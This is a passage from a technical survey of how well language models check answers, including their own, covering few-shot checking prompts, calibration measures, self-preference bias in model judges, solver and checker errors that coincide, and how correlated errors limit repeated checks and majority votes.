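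It is unclear how far the results apply to self-verification. The checker judged another model's answers and could see the correct one, so it was comparing two texts instead of working out whether an answer was true. It was also weak, matching the human labels in at most 68.5% of the NExT-QA cases, while the two people agreed with each other in 85%. A weak checker probably scores "yes" and "no" almost equally in many cases, and a small change in the scores can reverse all of those verdicts. A stronger checker's verdicts might change less.

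### One example that teaches a procedure

Ling and colleagues tested whether one worked example helped their step-by-step check, in which GPT-3.5-turbo sees a single step and the statements it cites.

| Task | Valid accepted, no example | Valid accepted, one example | Flawed caught, no example | Flawed caught, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84% | 84% | 26% | 84% |
| AQuA | 78% | 72% | 12% | 62% |
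| MATH | 90% | 70% | 28% | 76% |
| AddSub | 96% | 95% | 20% | 40% |
| Dates | 90% | 90% | 20% | 56% |
| Last letters | 12% | 96% | 80% | 6% |
| Average | 75% | 85% | 31% | 54% |

With the example, the checker was stricter on five of the six tasks taken together, and better at telling valid solutions from flawed ones. Its average acceptance of valid solutions on those tasks fell from 88% to 82%, while its detection of flawed ones rose from 21% to 64%. This raised $d'$, a measure of how well it separates the two, from about 0.4 to 1.3. Across all six tasks, average acceptance and detection both rose, but the rise in acceptance came entirely from the last-letter task.

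The example in the prompt has the verdict "no". It shows a step in a problem about buying fruit, followed by three named checks:

1. A *grounding check* looks for a source for every number in the step. It finds none for a 3 and a 6.
2. A *reasoning check* asks whether the logic answers the question. The step counts all the fruit, although the question is only about the cost of the apples.
3. A *calculation check* repeats the arithmetic. The step turns 5 + x + 2x into 5 + 4x instead of 5 + 3x.

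All three checks fail, and the prompt states that any failure makes the step incorrect.

The list of checks is more likely than the "no" verdict to have made the checker stricter, since it gives the checker specific things to look for. The verdict alone could make a checker lean towards "no", but then it would also reject more valid solutions. On GSM8K, the checker caught more than three times as many flawed solutions without rejecting more valid ones. Ling and colleagues did not test the same checks with a "yes" verdict, or a "no" verdict without the checks, so their results can't separate the two effects.

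The example had the opposite effect on the last-letter task, in which the solver joins the final letters of several words. Without an example, the checker accepted 12% of valid solutions and 20% of flawed ones. With the example, it accepted 96% of valid solutions and 94% of flawed ones. The checker went from rejecting most solutions to accepting nearly all of them, but it could not tell valid solutions from flawed ones in either case.

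Copying the "no" verdict would have produced the opposite change. The checking procedure explains the result better, because its grounding and calculation checks concern numbers and sums, which last-letter solutions hardly contain. A checker that finds nothing to test may report no errors. The scoring may have added to the effect, since Ling and colleagues counted replies such as "not applicable" as "yes".

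The example's grounding check also mistakenly treats the number 5 as given, although Alice gets 2 apples in the statements above it. GPT-3.5-turbo made similar mistakes on real cases, accepting a step that used an unsupported figure of 240 hours and rejecting another because it missed the number 120 in the cited statements. A worked check should at least be correct, though nothing shows that the flawed example caused these errors.

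Ling and colleagues' other comparison shows that a model can still accept most flawed solutions after seeing an example of each verdict. When GPT-3.5-turbo judged whole solutions without examples, it accepted 98% of the valid ones and caught 4% of the flawed ones. With two worked examples, one "no" and one "yes", it accepted 97% and caught 7%. Nearly all of the small improvement came from the questions about dates. The explanations in the two examples go through the solution line by line, but they don't set out separate checks and the conditions for failing them.

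### More examples and better probabilities

Kadavath and colleagues studied P(True) in 2022 using Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The models answered trivia questions, filled in missing words, did arithmetic, solved GSM8K problems and wrote short Python programs, then judged their own answers. More worked examples mainly improved the calibration of P(True) and had less effect on AUROC.

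A checker is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the answers to which it gives a P(True) of 0.7, about 70% should be correct. To measure this, Kadavath and colleagues sorted the probabilities into ten groups of equal size. If $x_i$ is the average probability in group $i$ and $y_i$ is the share of that group that was correct, the calibration error is:

$$E=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}|y_i-x_i|$$

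A checker can discriminate well between right and wrong answers and still be poorly calibrated. If it scored every right answer 0.52 and every wrong one 0.48, it would have a perfect AUROC of 1 but very poor calibration. The 52-billion-parameter model had a milder form of this problem. Its scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones, but in the runs that Kadavath and colleagues call zero-shot, P(True) was usually close to 0.5. On arithmetic, it was above 0.5 for almost every answer, right or wrong.

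The zero-shot runs used a fixed prompt with six handwritten examples, three true and three false, for every task, so they were not zero-shot in the usual sense. The runs with more examples had 20, and Kadavath and colleagues say they drew their few-shot examples at random from the test itself. The two sets of runs therefore differ in the number of examples, their source and probably their mix of true and false verdicts.

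The mix of right and wrong answers among the worked examples may explain much of the result. A random sample of the solver's answers shows roughly how often the solver is right. Shifting the model's probabilities to match that rate is justified and improves calibration, but it leaves AUROC unchanged.

A second measure, the *Brier score*, combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between P(True) and the truth, where $c_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

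$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-c_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. In every task, the checker scored best when it was shown 20 worked examples and several of the solver's attempts. But a checker can score well without telling right answers from wrong ones. If a weak solver gets only 5% of its programs right, a checker that answers 0.05 every time scores 0.0475.

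On GSM8K and programming, the six fixed examples did better than 20 examples by another measure, the accuracy of answers with a P(True) above 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that the length of these answers may be the reason. But the measure also depends on the threshold, because a stricter checker accepts fewer answers and a larger share of them is usually right.

Worked examples did not remove the largest model's strong bias against the answer "none of the above". When the researchers replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with this answer, the model chose it too rarely, even after seeing 5 or 20 examples. The researchers also asked models to state in words how confident they were that they could answer a question. In early experiments, examples gave no large benefit on unfamiliar tasks.

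They had more success training a model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, before it had proposed any answer. After training on trivia alone, the largest model had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.62 on GSM8K. Adding three other kinds of task to the training, none of them GSM8K, raised the GSM8K score to 0.75. Training can therefore improve discrimination on a new task, but it lacks the main convenience of worked examples, which is that they leave the model unchanged.

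### A model's own answers, and other attempts at the question

Kadavath and colleagues found that answers from smaller models were always easier to sort into right and wrong, whatever the size of the checker. A model was therefore worse at judging its own answers than a smaller model's. This could reflect an own-error effect, but it could also mean that weaker models make more obvious mistakes. Larger checkers were better, even at judging their own answers.

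Easy worked examples may therefore give a misleading picture of the task. Wrong answers that a prompt writer invents may be much easier to reject than those the solver produces. The examples would then show the format and the possible verdicts, but little about how to judge harder cases.

Showing the checker other attempts at the same question helped more. The model answers the question five times, and the prompt lists all five answers before asking about one of them. One list for "Who was the third president of the United States?" contains James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington, and the checker has to judge James Monroe. These are not worked examples, because the prompt doesn't label the attempts as right or wrong. Jefferson appears twice and Monroe once, which is some evidence against Monroe, and the checker can also see alternatives in the list.

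Showing the model several of the solver's answers before it judged one improved performance substantially on trivia, missing-word questions and arithmetic. It helped less on GSM8K and programming, probably because two long solutions can agree without looking alike. Much of the extra information may be how often the solver repeats an answer, which a majority vote also uses.

### Using solved problems to rank answers

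A checking prompt normally needs examples with verdicts, which someone has to prepare. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples*, avoid this by reusing the solved problems that were already in the solver's prompt. Their method, ReFeri, never asks for a verdict. It scores a candidate answer $r$ to a question $q$ from the probabilities that a model assigns to the text:

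$$S(r)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log P(r_t\mid q,X,r_{<t})-\big[\log P(a^*\mid q^*,X')-\log P(a^*\mid q^*)\big]$$

Here $X$ is the set of solved problems, $r_t$ is the $t$-th of the candidate's $L$ tokens, and $r_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. The average before the minus sign is high when the candidate is a likely continuation of the solved problems. To compute the penalty in brackets, the program takes the solved problem most similar to the new question, with question $q^*$ and answer $a^*$, and replaces it in the set with the new question and the candidate, which gives $X'$. It then measures how much $X'$ helps the model predict $a^*$. If it helps a lot, the penalty is large, because the candidate may resemble the solved problems only in style. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a large penalty can also reflect sound reasoning that the two answers share.

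One experiment sampled five answers per question from each of three models and kept the highest-scoring one. Across seven sets of problems, accuracy was on average 8.2% higher in relative terms than with a random choice among the five, and 2.6% higher than with the best competing method. Most of the gain came from the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy rose from 43.4% to 51.3%. GPT-4o's rose from 68.4% to 71.5%.

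These gains must come from better discrimination, because the method only ranks answers to the same question and has no threshold to move. They are evidence that worked examples can provide useful information for checking answers even when the examples contain no verdicts. But Llama-3.1-8B calculated the scores for all three models, so only the results for its own answers are self-verification. The six methods in the main comparison did not include plain majority voting, although one asked a model to pick the answer most consistent with the rest.

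### Judging evidence and relevance

More examples do not reliably help when a model has to judge evidence. *CGBench* (2025), a test based on clinical genetics research, includes a task in which models verify evidence from scientific papers. GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.657 with 10 examples, 0.633 with 20 and 0.639 with 30. DeepSeek-R1's best score was 0.641, with five examples that included the full text of the papers. When the examples contained only descriptions, it scored lower than with no examples. Weng and colleagues had also found little difference between two and eight examples in backward checking. Without examples, most models in the genetics test were much better at accepting good evidence than at rejecting bad evidence. The F1 scores don't show whether examples corrected this imbalance.

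*Relevance judging*, in which a model decides whether a document answers a search query, is a similar task. Search engine developers use these judgements to compare systems. *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (2026) notes that results can depend on which examples the prompt contains and where they appear, and that adding more examples does not necessarily help.

Checkers also start from very different thresholds. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) gave three models no worked examples and had them judge Wikipedia articles that people had already judged for relevance. The table includes only irrelevant articles that search systems had ranked among the top 100 results, and $d'$ and $c$ are calculated from the published rates for the 2009 collection.

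| Model | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 70% | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61% | 22% | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 19% | 1.0 | +0.3 |

Llama-3.1-8B appears to be the most accurate model on relevant articles and the least accurate on irrelevant ones, but the models differ mostly in how readily they judge an article relevant. Examples that make Llama-3.1-8B suitably strict could make GPT-4o-mini reject far too many articles.

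Saha and colleagues also showed models six example articles with the relevant passages marked, then had them copy out the relevant passages from another article. Every article in this test was relevant, but GPT-4.1-mini sometimes replied that it contained no relevant information. It did so 19 times in 4,858 cases when the examples used very short articles, 340 times when they used articles of intermediate length, and 173 times when they used longer ones. Every example contained a relevant passage, so the mix of verdicts cannot explain this eighteenfold difference. Evidently, the content of examples can also move a threshold.

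Changing the examples often reduced one kind of error but increased another. With very short articles as examples, 62% of the text that GPT-4.1-mini copied was relevant, and it found 72% of the relevant text. With longer articles, it copied more relevant and more irrelevant text, and the figures changed to 58% and 81%.

Choosing examples deliberately improved results on the hardest articles, where earlier attempts had mostly copied irrelevant text. When the examples were articles in which only a small part was relevant, the average share of GPT-4o-mini's copied text that was relevant rose from 25% to 34%. When a large part of each example was relevant, the share fell to 16%. Saha and colleagues think the first kind of example teaches the model to ignore surrounding material. But they did not report how much relevant text the model missed on these articles, so it may simply have copied less.

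In a 2025 study, McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald used one Llama model to compare seven ways of choosing examples. They recommend using many examples from the same query as the document being judged. For answer checking, the equivalent would be other answers to the same question, already marked right or wrong. A user who has those marks usually knows the correct answer and doesn't need a checker.

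### Writing and testing a checking prompt

The simplest precaution is to use as many false verdicts as true ones. Ahmad and colleagues point out that prompt writers tend to choose good answers as examples, so they unintentionally include more true verdicts than false ones. However, the natural mix should stay if the examples are a random sample of the solver's own answers and the user wants a calibrated probability.

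The false examples should be mistakes the solver really makes, and the checks they demonstrate should suit the task. The last-letter results suggest that a procedure designed for arithmetic can give a checker nothing to look for in other kinds of problem.

One set of examples is not enough to judge a prompt. Ahmad and colleagues recommend drawing at least four random sets and reporting the average and spread for each condition. Researchers should also test the same answers without examples, because examples sometimes make a checker worse. To isolate the effect of the mix of verdicts, a researcher could keep the questions and their order the same and change only the candidate answers and their verdicts, replacing a right answer marked "true" with a wrong one marked "false".

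Any comparison should report both the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate, measured on answers already marked by people or against an answer key. If the checker gives scores, it should also report AUROC. Sample size matters most for the rarer kind of answer. With 87 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 38% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. If a solver is right 95% of the time, a sample of 200 contains only about 10 wrong answers, and the uncertainty grows to about 30 points either way.

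## Whether the checker repeats the solver's mistakes

A false acceptance rate shows how often a checker accepts wrong answers, but not why. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" as the capital of Australia and then marks its own answer as true. It could do so for any of these reasons:

- *General leniency*: it marks most answers as true, whoever wrote them.
- *Preference for familiar text*: it favours wording and reasoning like its own.
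- *A shared mistake*: it has learned the wrong capital or misreads the question, so the same error misleads it twice.

A stricter threshold would reduce general leniency, and having another model reword the answer might remove a preference for familiar text, but neither would supply a missing fact. The table shows the results each cause would produce in three tests if it acted alone.

| Cause | Acceptance of other models' wrong answers | Acceptance of the same wrong answer in another model's words | Solving again with the answer hidden |
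|---|---|---|---|
| General leniency | As high as for its own | As high as for its own | Often gives a different answer |
| Familiar text | Lower | Lower | Often gives a different answer |
| Shared mistake | Lower, unless the other model made the same mistake | As high as for its own | Gives the same wrong answer |

### Leniency in an audit of medical questions

*Verification Mirage*, by Jin, Zhao and colleagues, presents an audit called VeriMap. Six small open vision-language models answered questions about medical images from five collections. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh context, where it saw the image, the question and its answer, but not the correct one.

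The checkers accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers on average. Their balanced accuracy was between 52% and 60% in the five collections, which implies that they accepted a little over 80% of the right answers. They were lenient and also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a stricter threshold would probably have removed right answers almost as fast as wrong ones.

Jin and colleagues tested whether the verdicts depended on the image by replacing it with the most similar other image in the same collection. The checkers still accepted 74% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 80% of the right ones. The new image may sometimes have shown the same condition, so this doesn't prove that the checkers ignored the image. But if they had accepted right answers mainly because of the original image, replacing it should have lowered acceptance of right answers far more than acceptance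 of wrong ones.

Medical images may be an unusually hard case. In a smaller comparison, five models accepted their own wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones.

Recent models can also make checks that are too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, write programs to check the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs accepted 23% of the valid solutions. Writing a checking program is a different task from giving a verdict, however.

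### A model's own errors and other models' errors

General leniency would make a checker accept its own errors and other models' errors equally often. To test this, Jin and colleagues collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had every model judge all of them without knowing who wrote them. They then fitted a statistical model to the verdicts. In simplified form, the log-odds that checker $j$ accepts a wrong answer from solver $i$ are:

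$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})}=v_j+g_i+d+s_j\,\mathbf{1}[i=j]+u$$

Here $v_j$ is the checker's general leniency, and $g_i$ is how readily checkers in general accept the solver's errors. $d$ accounts for differences between collections, and $u$ for differences between individual questions and answers. The bracket equals 1 when the checker wrote the answer itself, so $s_j$ measures the own-error effect.

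All six checkers were more likely to accept a wrong answer when it was their own, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher. For example, a checker that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers (odds of 60 to 40) would accept 78% of its own at the low end of this range and 93% at the high end.

The effect could still be part of a general preference for the model's own answers, right or wrong. Jin and colleagues therefore ran another test on 1,200 answers, half of them right and half wrong. On average, the checkers accepted their own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right answers. For wrong answers, the difference was 17.6 points. A general preference therefore doesn't fully explain the own-error effect, though the results varied widely between models. The difference was 36 points for wrong answers and 10 for right answers with Gemma-4-E4B, but 6 for wrong answers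 and 13 for right answers with Phi-4-Multimodal.

Even the 10.5 points may have little to do with familiar text. A model's own right answers all come from questions it could answer, while other models' right answers include some to questions it would have got wrong. A checker that judged only by what it knew would also accept more of its own right answers than of other models'. Jin and colleagues mention shared blind spots and answer style as possible mechanisms, but do not claim to have identified the mechanism.

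### How much is preference for familiar text?

Most research on this preference uses a different task, in which a model compares two answers and picks the better one. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) had models compare news summaries and found that models' preference for their own summaries correlated with their ability to recognise them. Wataoka and colleagues then suggested that familiarity causes the preference, because they found that models rated text with low *perplexity* (text they assign a high probability) more favourably than people did.

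Familiarity in this sense does not fully explain the preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' own outputs with other outputs of similar perplexity, using a ratio in which 1 means no preference. Among the most familiar outputs, the ratio was 1.48 for programming tasks but 1.03 for health questions. For programming, it rose to 1.88 when the judge had identified the output as its own.

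Another explanation is that the judge was guessing. If a model cannot answer a question, it may also be unable to tell its own wrong answer from another model's right one, and it will then choose its own about half the time. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question. The self-preference that remains is:

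$$\Delta=P(\text{prefers its own wrong answer})-P(\text{prefers another model's wrong answer})$$

On a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B preferred its own wrong answer 35.5% of the time, but $\Delta$ was only 0.3 points. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own 62.0% of the time and the substitute 42.7%, so $\Delta$ was 19.3 points. Across 37,448 comparisons, uncertainty about the question explained an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news summary experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo favoured their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than other models' inferior summaries.

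Larger models kept more of the preference. On the same knowledge questions, $\Delta$ rose from 2.8 points for Qwen2.5 3B to 19.3 for Qwen2.5 72B, though the larger model had only 50 wrong answers to test. The overall findings were similar, but less precise, when the substitute gave the same wrong answer as the judge. A false belief would support that answer whoever wrote it, so the remaining preference seems to depend on the wording or the reasoning. Having the judge reason before choosing did not reliably reduce this preference.

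Self-preference persists in recent models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers with authorship hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did on average, by a mean of 1.22 places. The difference was 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

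Labelling each answer with the model that wrote it reduced the average self-preference by about 0.09 places, so the models do not need a label to favour their own answers. A strict judge can also favour its own answers. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but it ranked them 2.22 places higher.

A ranking does not show whether a model would label a wrong answer as true, and the doctors had not finished reviewing the answers. A model that has learned false information about a treatment would rank an answer based on it higher, whatever the answer's style. The results from Ansari and colleagues therefore do not show whether a model ranked an answer higher because the text was familiar or because it shared the answer's mistake.

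### Making the same mistake again

Solving the question again gives more direct evidence of shared mistakes, because the model has no earlier text to favour. Jin and colleagues gave the models questions they had already answered wrongly and hid their earlier answers. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. A separate count of 1,503 wrong answers shows the other outcomes as well:

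| Result of solving again | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Same error, or one compatible with it | 75.7% |
| Different error, or unclear | 16.0% |
| Right answer | 8.3% |

Some of this repetition may come from a low temperature, which makes a model repeat any answer. Whatever the cause, solving the problem again was a poor check. Accepting an answer when the new one agreed with it let through between 83% and 95% of the wrong answers in each collection, more than the ordinary check did.

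Hiding the draft had worked better in Chain-of-Verification, which breaks a draft into smaller questions, probably because a model may know where a politician was born even if it wrongly included her in a list. In the medical audit, the model faced the same question about the same image, so whatever had misled it could mislead it again. A solver that misreads "fewer" in the problem about Tom's marbles can also repeat the mistake when working backwards. Most such errors remained after five rounds of self-correction in the medical audit. Jin and colleagues propose a repair called MirageCheck, which looks for a visible detail that would distinguish between two possible answers.

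If the model never learned the relevant fact, its verdict may be no better than a guess. Davidson and colleagues found this with GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest GPT 5.4 model they tested, whose verdicts on their sets of facts were at chance level. The larger versions could still tell right facts from wrong ones.

### Checkers from other model families

If a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, a different model should be a better checker. Lu and colleagues tested this with 37 models on nine benchmarks. These covered logic, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, mathematics, science and general knowledge. They measured the benefit of each pairing by its *verifier gain*:

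$$\text{Gain}=\text{Precision}-\text{Solver accuracy}$$

*Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are right. In the first section's example, the solver got 60 of 100 questions right, and checker A accepted 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones. Its precision was 54/66, or 82%, a gain of 22 points over the solver's 60%. A checker that judges every answer true has a gain of 0.

The gain estimates how much accuracy would improve if the solver kept producing answers until the checker accepted one. In tests of 144 pairings with up to ten attempts, it predicted the actual improvement well. But the gain depends on the threshold. With the stricter threshold in the same example, checker A accepted 42 right answers and 4 wrong ones, which raised the gain to 31 points even though the checker was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The solver also needs more attempts with a stricter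 threshold, because the checker rejects more right answers.

The main comparison covered 21 models that had been trained further after their initial training on text. Checking helped most when the checker came from a different family than the solver, less when it came from the same family, and least when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

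Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the models' solutions were by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then comparing the lists from each pair of models. Across 108 pairings of models from different families, checkers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, and the gain from checking was smaller. Either a preference for familiar reasoning or shared mistakes could explain this, since two models that misread a question in the same way will also write similar solutions.

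A model that checks its work while solving may also leave fewer mistakes for a separate check to find. The Qwen3 models nearly always wrote phrases such as "let me check" while solving, and the DeepSeek models did so in 73% of their outputs. Both families gained very little from self-verification. The older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models rarely used such phrases and gained more. A model that has already corrected its easier mistakes is left mainly with those its own checking misses. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison involves only four families, which differ in many other ways.

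Training for reasoning had a similar effect. It raised the average accuracy of the Qwen3 solvers by 35.4 points and that of the Qwen2.5 solvers by 8.2. In both families, it also made the models accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from self-verification, but made them more useful for checking answers from other families.

These averages may exaggerate the disadvantage of self-verification for strong models. A model that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points from checking its own answers. Its average as a checker of other families includes weaker solvers, which have more room to improve and may make more obvious mistakes.

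### Stronger solvers make errors that are harder to catch

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (*Variation in Verification*, 2025) examined that last possibility by having 15 models check one another's answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one. To make the comparison fair, the researchers used only problems that every solver had answered wrongly at least once.

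Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, but that is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, because nearly all the checkers caught fewer errors as solvers became stronger. Solutions from weak solvers often contain contradictions or other visible mistakes. A strong solver's solution may miss a case early on but be correct from there, so it is consistent even though the answer is wrong.

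The difference greatly changes how likely an accepted answer is to be right. Suppose the checker accepts 95% of right answers from either solver, and half of each solver's answers are right. An accepted answer then has a 75% chance of being right if the checker accepts 32% of wrong answers, but only a 53% chance if it accepts 83% of them.

A strong model can therefore be poor at catching its own errors even if it has no special tendency to accept them. The medical audit adjusts for this with the term $g_i$, which measures how readily all the checkers accept a given solver's errors. Lu and colleagues report averages for self-verification and for other families without this adjustment.

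A checker's own mistakes also lead it to reject right answers. Zhou and colleagues noticed that checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. Such a check is only as reliable as the checker's ability to solve the problem. On hard problems, the checker's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the false rejections they examined.

### What shared mistakes do to repeated checks

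Suppose a program checks an answer against four premises separately, and each check accepts a wrong answer half the time. If the checks are independent, a wrong answer passes all four with probability $0.5^4$, or about 6%.

Now suppose that in 40% of cases the model has misread something that affects every check, so the wrong answer always passes. In the other 60%, each check independently accepts the wrong answer one time in six. A single check still has a false acceptance rate of 50%:

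$$0.4\times 1+0.6\times\tfrac{1}{6}=0.5$$

But the chance of passing all four is now:

$$0.4\times 1+0.6\times\left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^4\approx 0.40$$

The extra checks catch nearly all the errors that a single check would sometimes catch, but none that come from the shared misreading. The next table applies this to a solver with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, assuming that each check independently accepts 95% of right answers.

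| Checks that an answer must pass | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 57.0 | 20.0 | 74% | 14 points |
| Four, independent | 48.9 | 2.5 | 95% | 35 points |
| Four, with the shared misreading | 48.9 | 16.0 | 75% | 15 points |

With the shared misreading, the three extra checks raise precision by only about one point and reject eight more right answers.

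*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) generalises this calculation by giving each wrong answer its own probability $\alpha$ of passing a check. The chance that a wrong answer passes $k$ checks is then the average of $\alpha^k$ over all the solver's errors. As $k$ grows, errors with $\alpha$ near 1 dominate this average because they keep passing. The model assumes that checks of the same answer are independent given its $\alpha$.

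A checker may therefore catch most random mistakes but accept nearly all the mistakes its solver tends to make. This would help explain why the checkers Mukherjee and colleagues tested did better on planted errors than on natural ones.

The *effective number of checks* summarises the loss in one figure. For $n$ checks whose errors have an average correlation of $r$, it is:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

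A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means the checks always fail together. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging $n$ independent verdicts divides the variance by $n$, but averaging correlated ones divides it only by $n_{\text{eff}}$.

For two checks of the same wrong answer, the correlation is the variance of $\alpha$ divided by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the false acceptance rate of one check. In the example, the average of $\alpha^2$ is $0.4+0.6/36$, or 0.417, so:

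$$r=\frac{0.417-0.5^2}{0.5\times 0.5}\approx 0.67,\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{4}{1+3\times 0.67}\approx 1.3$$

The four checks are therefore equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. Adding more checks could not raise this number above $1/r$, which is 1.5. The formula doesn't give the chance of passing every check, because that depends on how $\alpha$ varies between errors.

Majority votes have the same problem. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) reports a simulation of five checks with the same individual error rate, varying how their errors depended on each other. When the errors were independent, the majority's balanced accuracy was 11.0 points higher than a single check's. When the errors had a common cause in the prompt, the gain was 5.1 points. In the worst case, where the errors were deliberately aligned, the majority did 1.3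 points worse than a single check.

### Nine models worth about two votes

Using several different models reduces the correlation between errors but may not remove it. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs of sentences, and Kohli counted a judgement as wrong if it differed from the most common human label.

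The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models' votes were equivalent to $9/(1+8\times 0.391)$, or 2.18, independent votes. At this correlation, even a very large panel would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, and the first five models provided 1.96.

The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, about the same as the best single model, which scored 71.8%. A simulation with the same individual error rates but independent votes predicted that the majority would be right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their votes were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

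Two other sets of sentences gave similar results, with 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes, and the best model was more accurate than the panel on both. Some of the apparent errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But adjusting for that disagreement explained only 6.8% of the gap between simulated and actual accuracy in the main test, or 13.5% with a finer adjustment.

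Kohli's models labelled sentences rather than checking candidate answers, so the correlation could differ for checkers. Repeated checks by one model would probably be more correlated than checks by nine different models, because the repeated checks all come from a model with the same training.

Combining more recent models also brought little gain in the one comparison that *SciTrue* (2026) makes. Its system for checking scientific claims already included GPT-5.5, and adding Claude Fable 5 raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.2% on 352 pairs of claims, a difference of about two pairs. *SciTrue* suggests that models' errors become more correlated as the models improve, but the system's accuracy was also already so high that there was little room for improvement.

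### Evidence that self-checks still work

Some models can still catch many of their own errors. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent competition problems, most of which required proofs. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake.

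Each model then judged the steps in its own solutions. On all but a few problems, it judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that verifying a solution is easier than producing one.

That comparison needs a baseline. If 60% of a solution's steps are right, a checker that accepts every step will also judge 60% of them correctly. The models' average scores were above this baseline, so they had some ability to find errors in their own steps. Balanced accuracy, for which accepting every step gives 50%, shows more clearly how well they could tell right steps from wrong ones. Over the steps from all three models, it was 86.5% for GPT-5, 83.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.

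A model may have a low detection rate on its own errors because those errors are hard for other models to find too. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions. But GPT-5's detection rate was also lowest on Gemini's errors, so they were probably hard to find. All three checkers, including Claude Sonnet 4 itself, had their highest detection rates on Claude's errors.

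This differs from the medical audit, in which every checker was more likely to accept its own errors, even after adjusting for how hard they were to catch. The type of task may be one reason. A checker can recalculate a step in a proof or look for a missing case, but if it misreads a scan, it can only look at the same scan again. The models in the medical audit were also much smaller. A check is therefore less useful when the checker tends to repeat the solver's mistakes, but it still has some value, and how much is lost depends on the task and the model.

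Pandit and colleagues also compared repeated checks with longer ones, using the open model gpt-oss-20B. A majority vote over up to 16 quick checks was no better than a single quick check, as one would expect if the checks kept missing the same errors. Letting the model reason for longer in one check raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9 on a 0-to-100 scale that gives equal weight to accepting right steps and rejecting wrong ones. GPT-5 and the larger gpt-oss-120B also improved with longer reasoning. The same model can therefore find some of the errors that its quick checks repeatedly miss.

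## Using the verdict to choose, withhold or revise an answer

When a checker returns "false", a program can have the solver sample a new answer, withhold the answer, or ask the solver to revise it. A mistaken verdict does more harm in some of these uses than in others. At its lower threshold, checker A from the first section rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. Suppose that revision corrects 20% of the wrong answers it is applied to and spoils half of the right ones.

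| What happens to a rejected answer | Solver right 60% of the time | Solver right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 60% right | 95% right |
| Solver draws new answers until one passes | up to 82% right | up to 98% right |
| Program withholds it | 66% answered, 82% of those right | 87% answered, 98% of those right |
| Solver revises it once | 63% right | 91% right |

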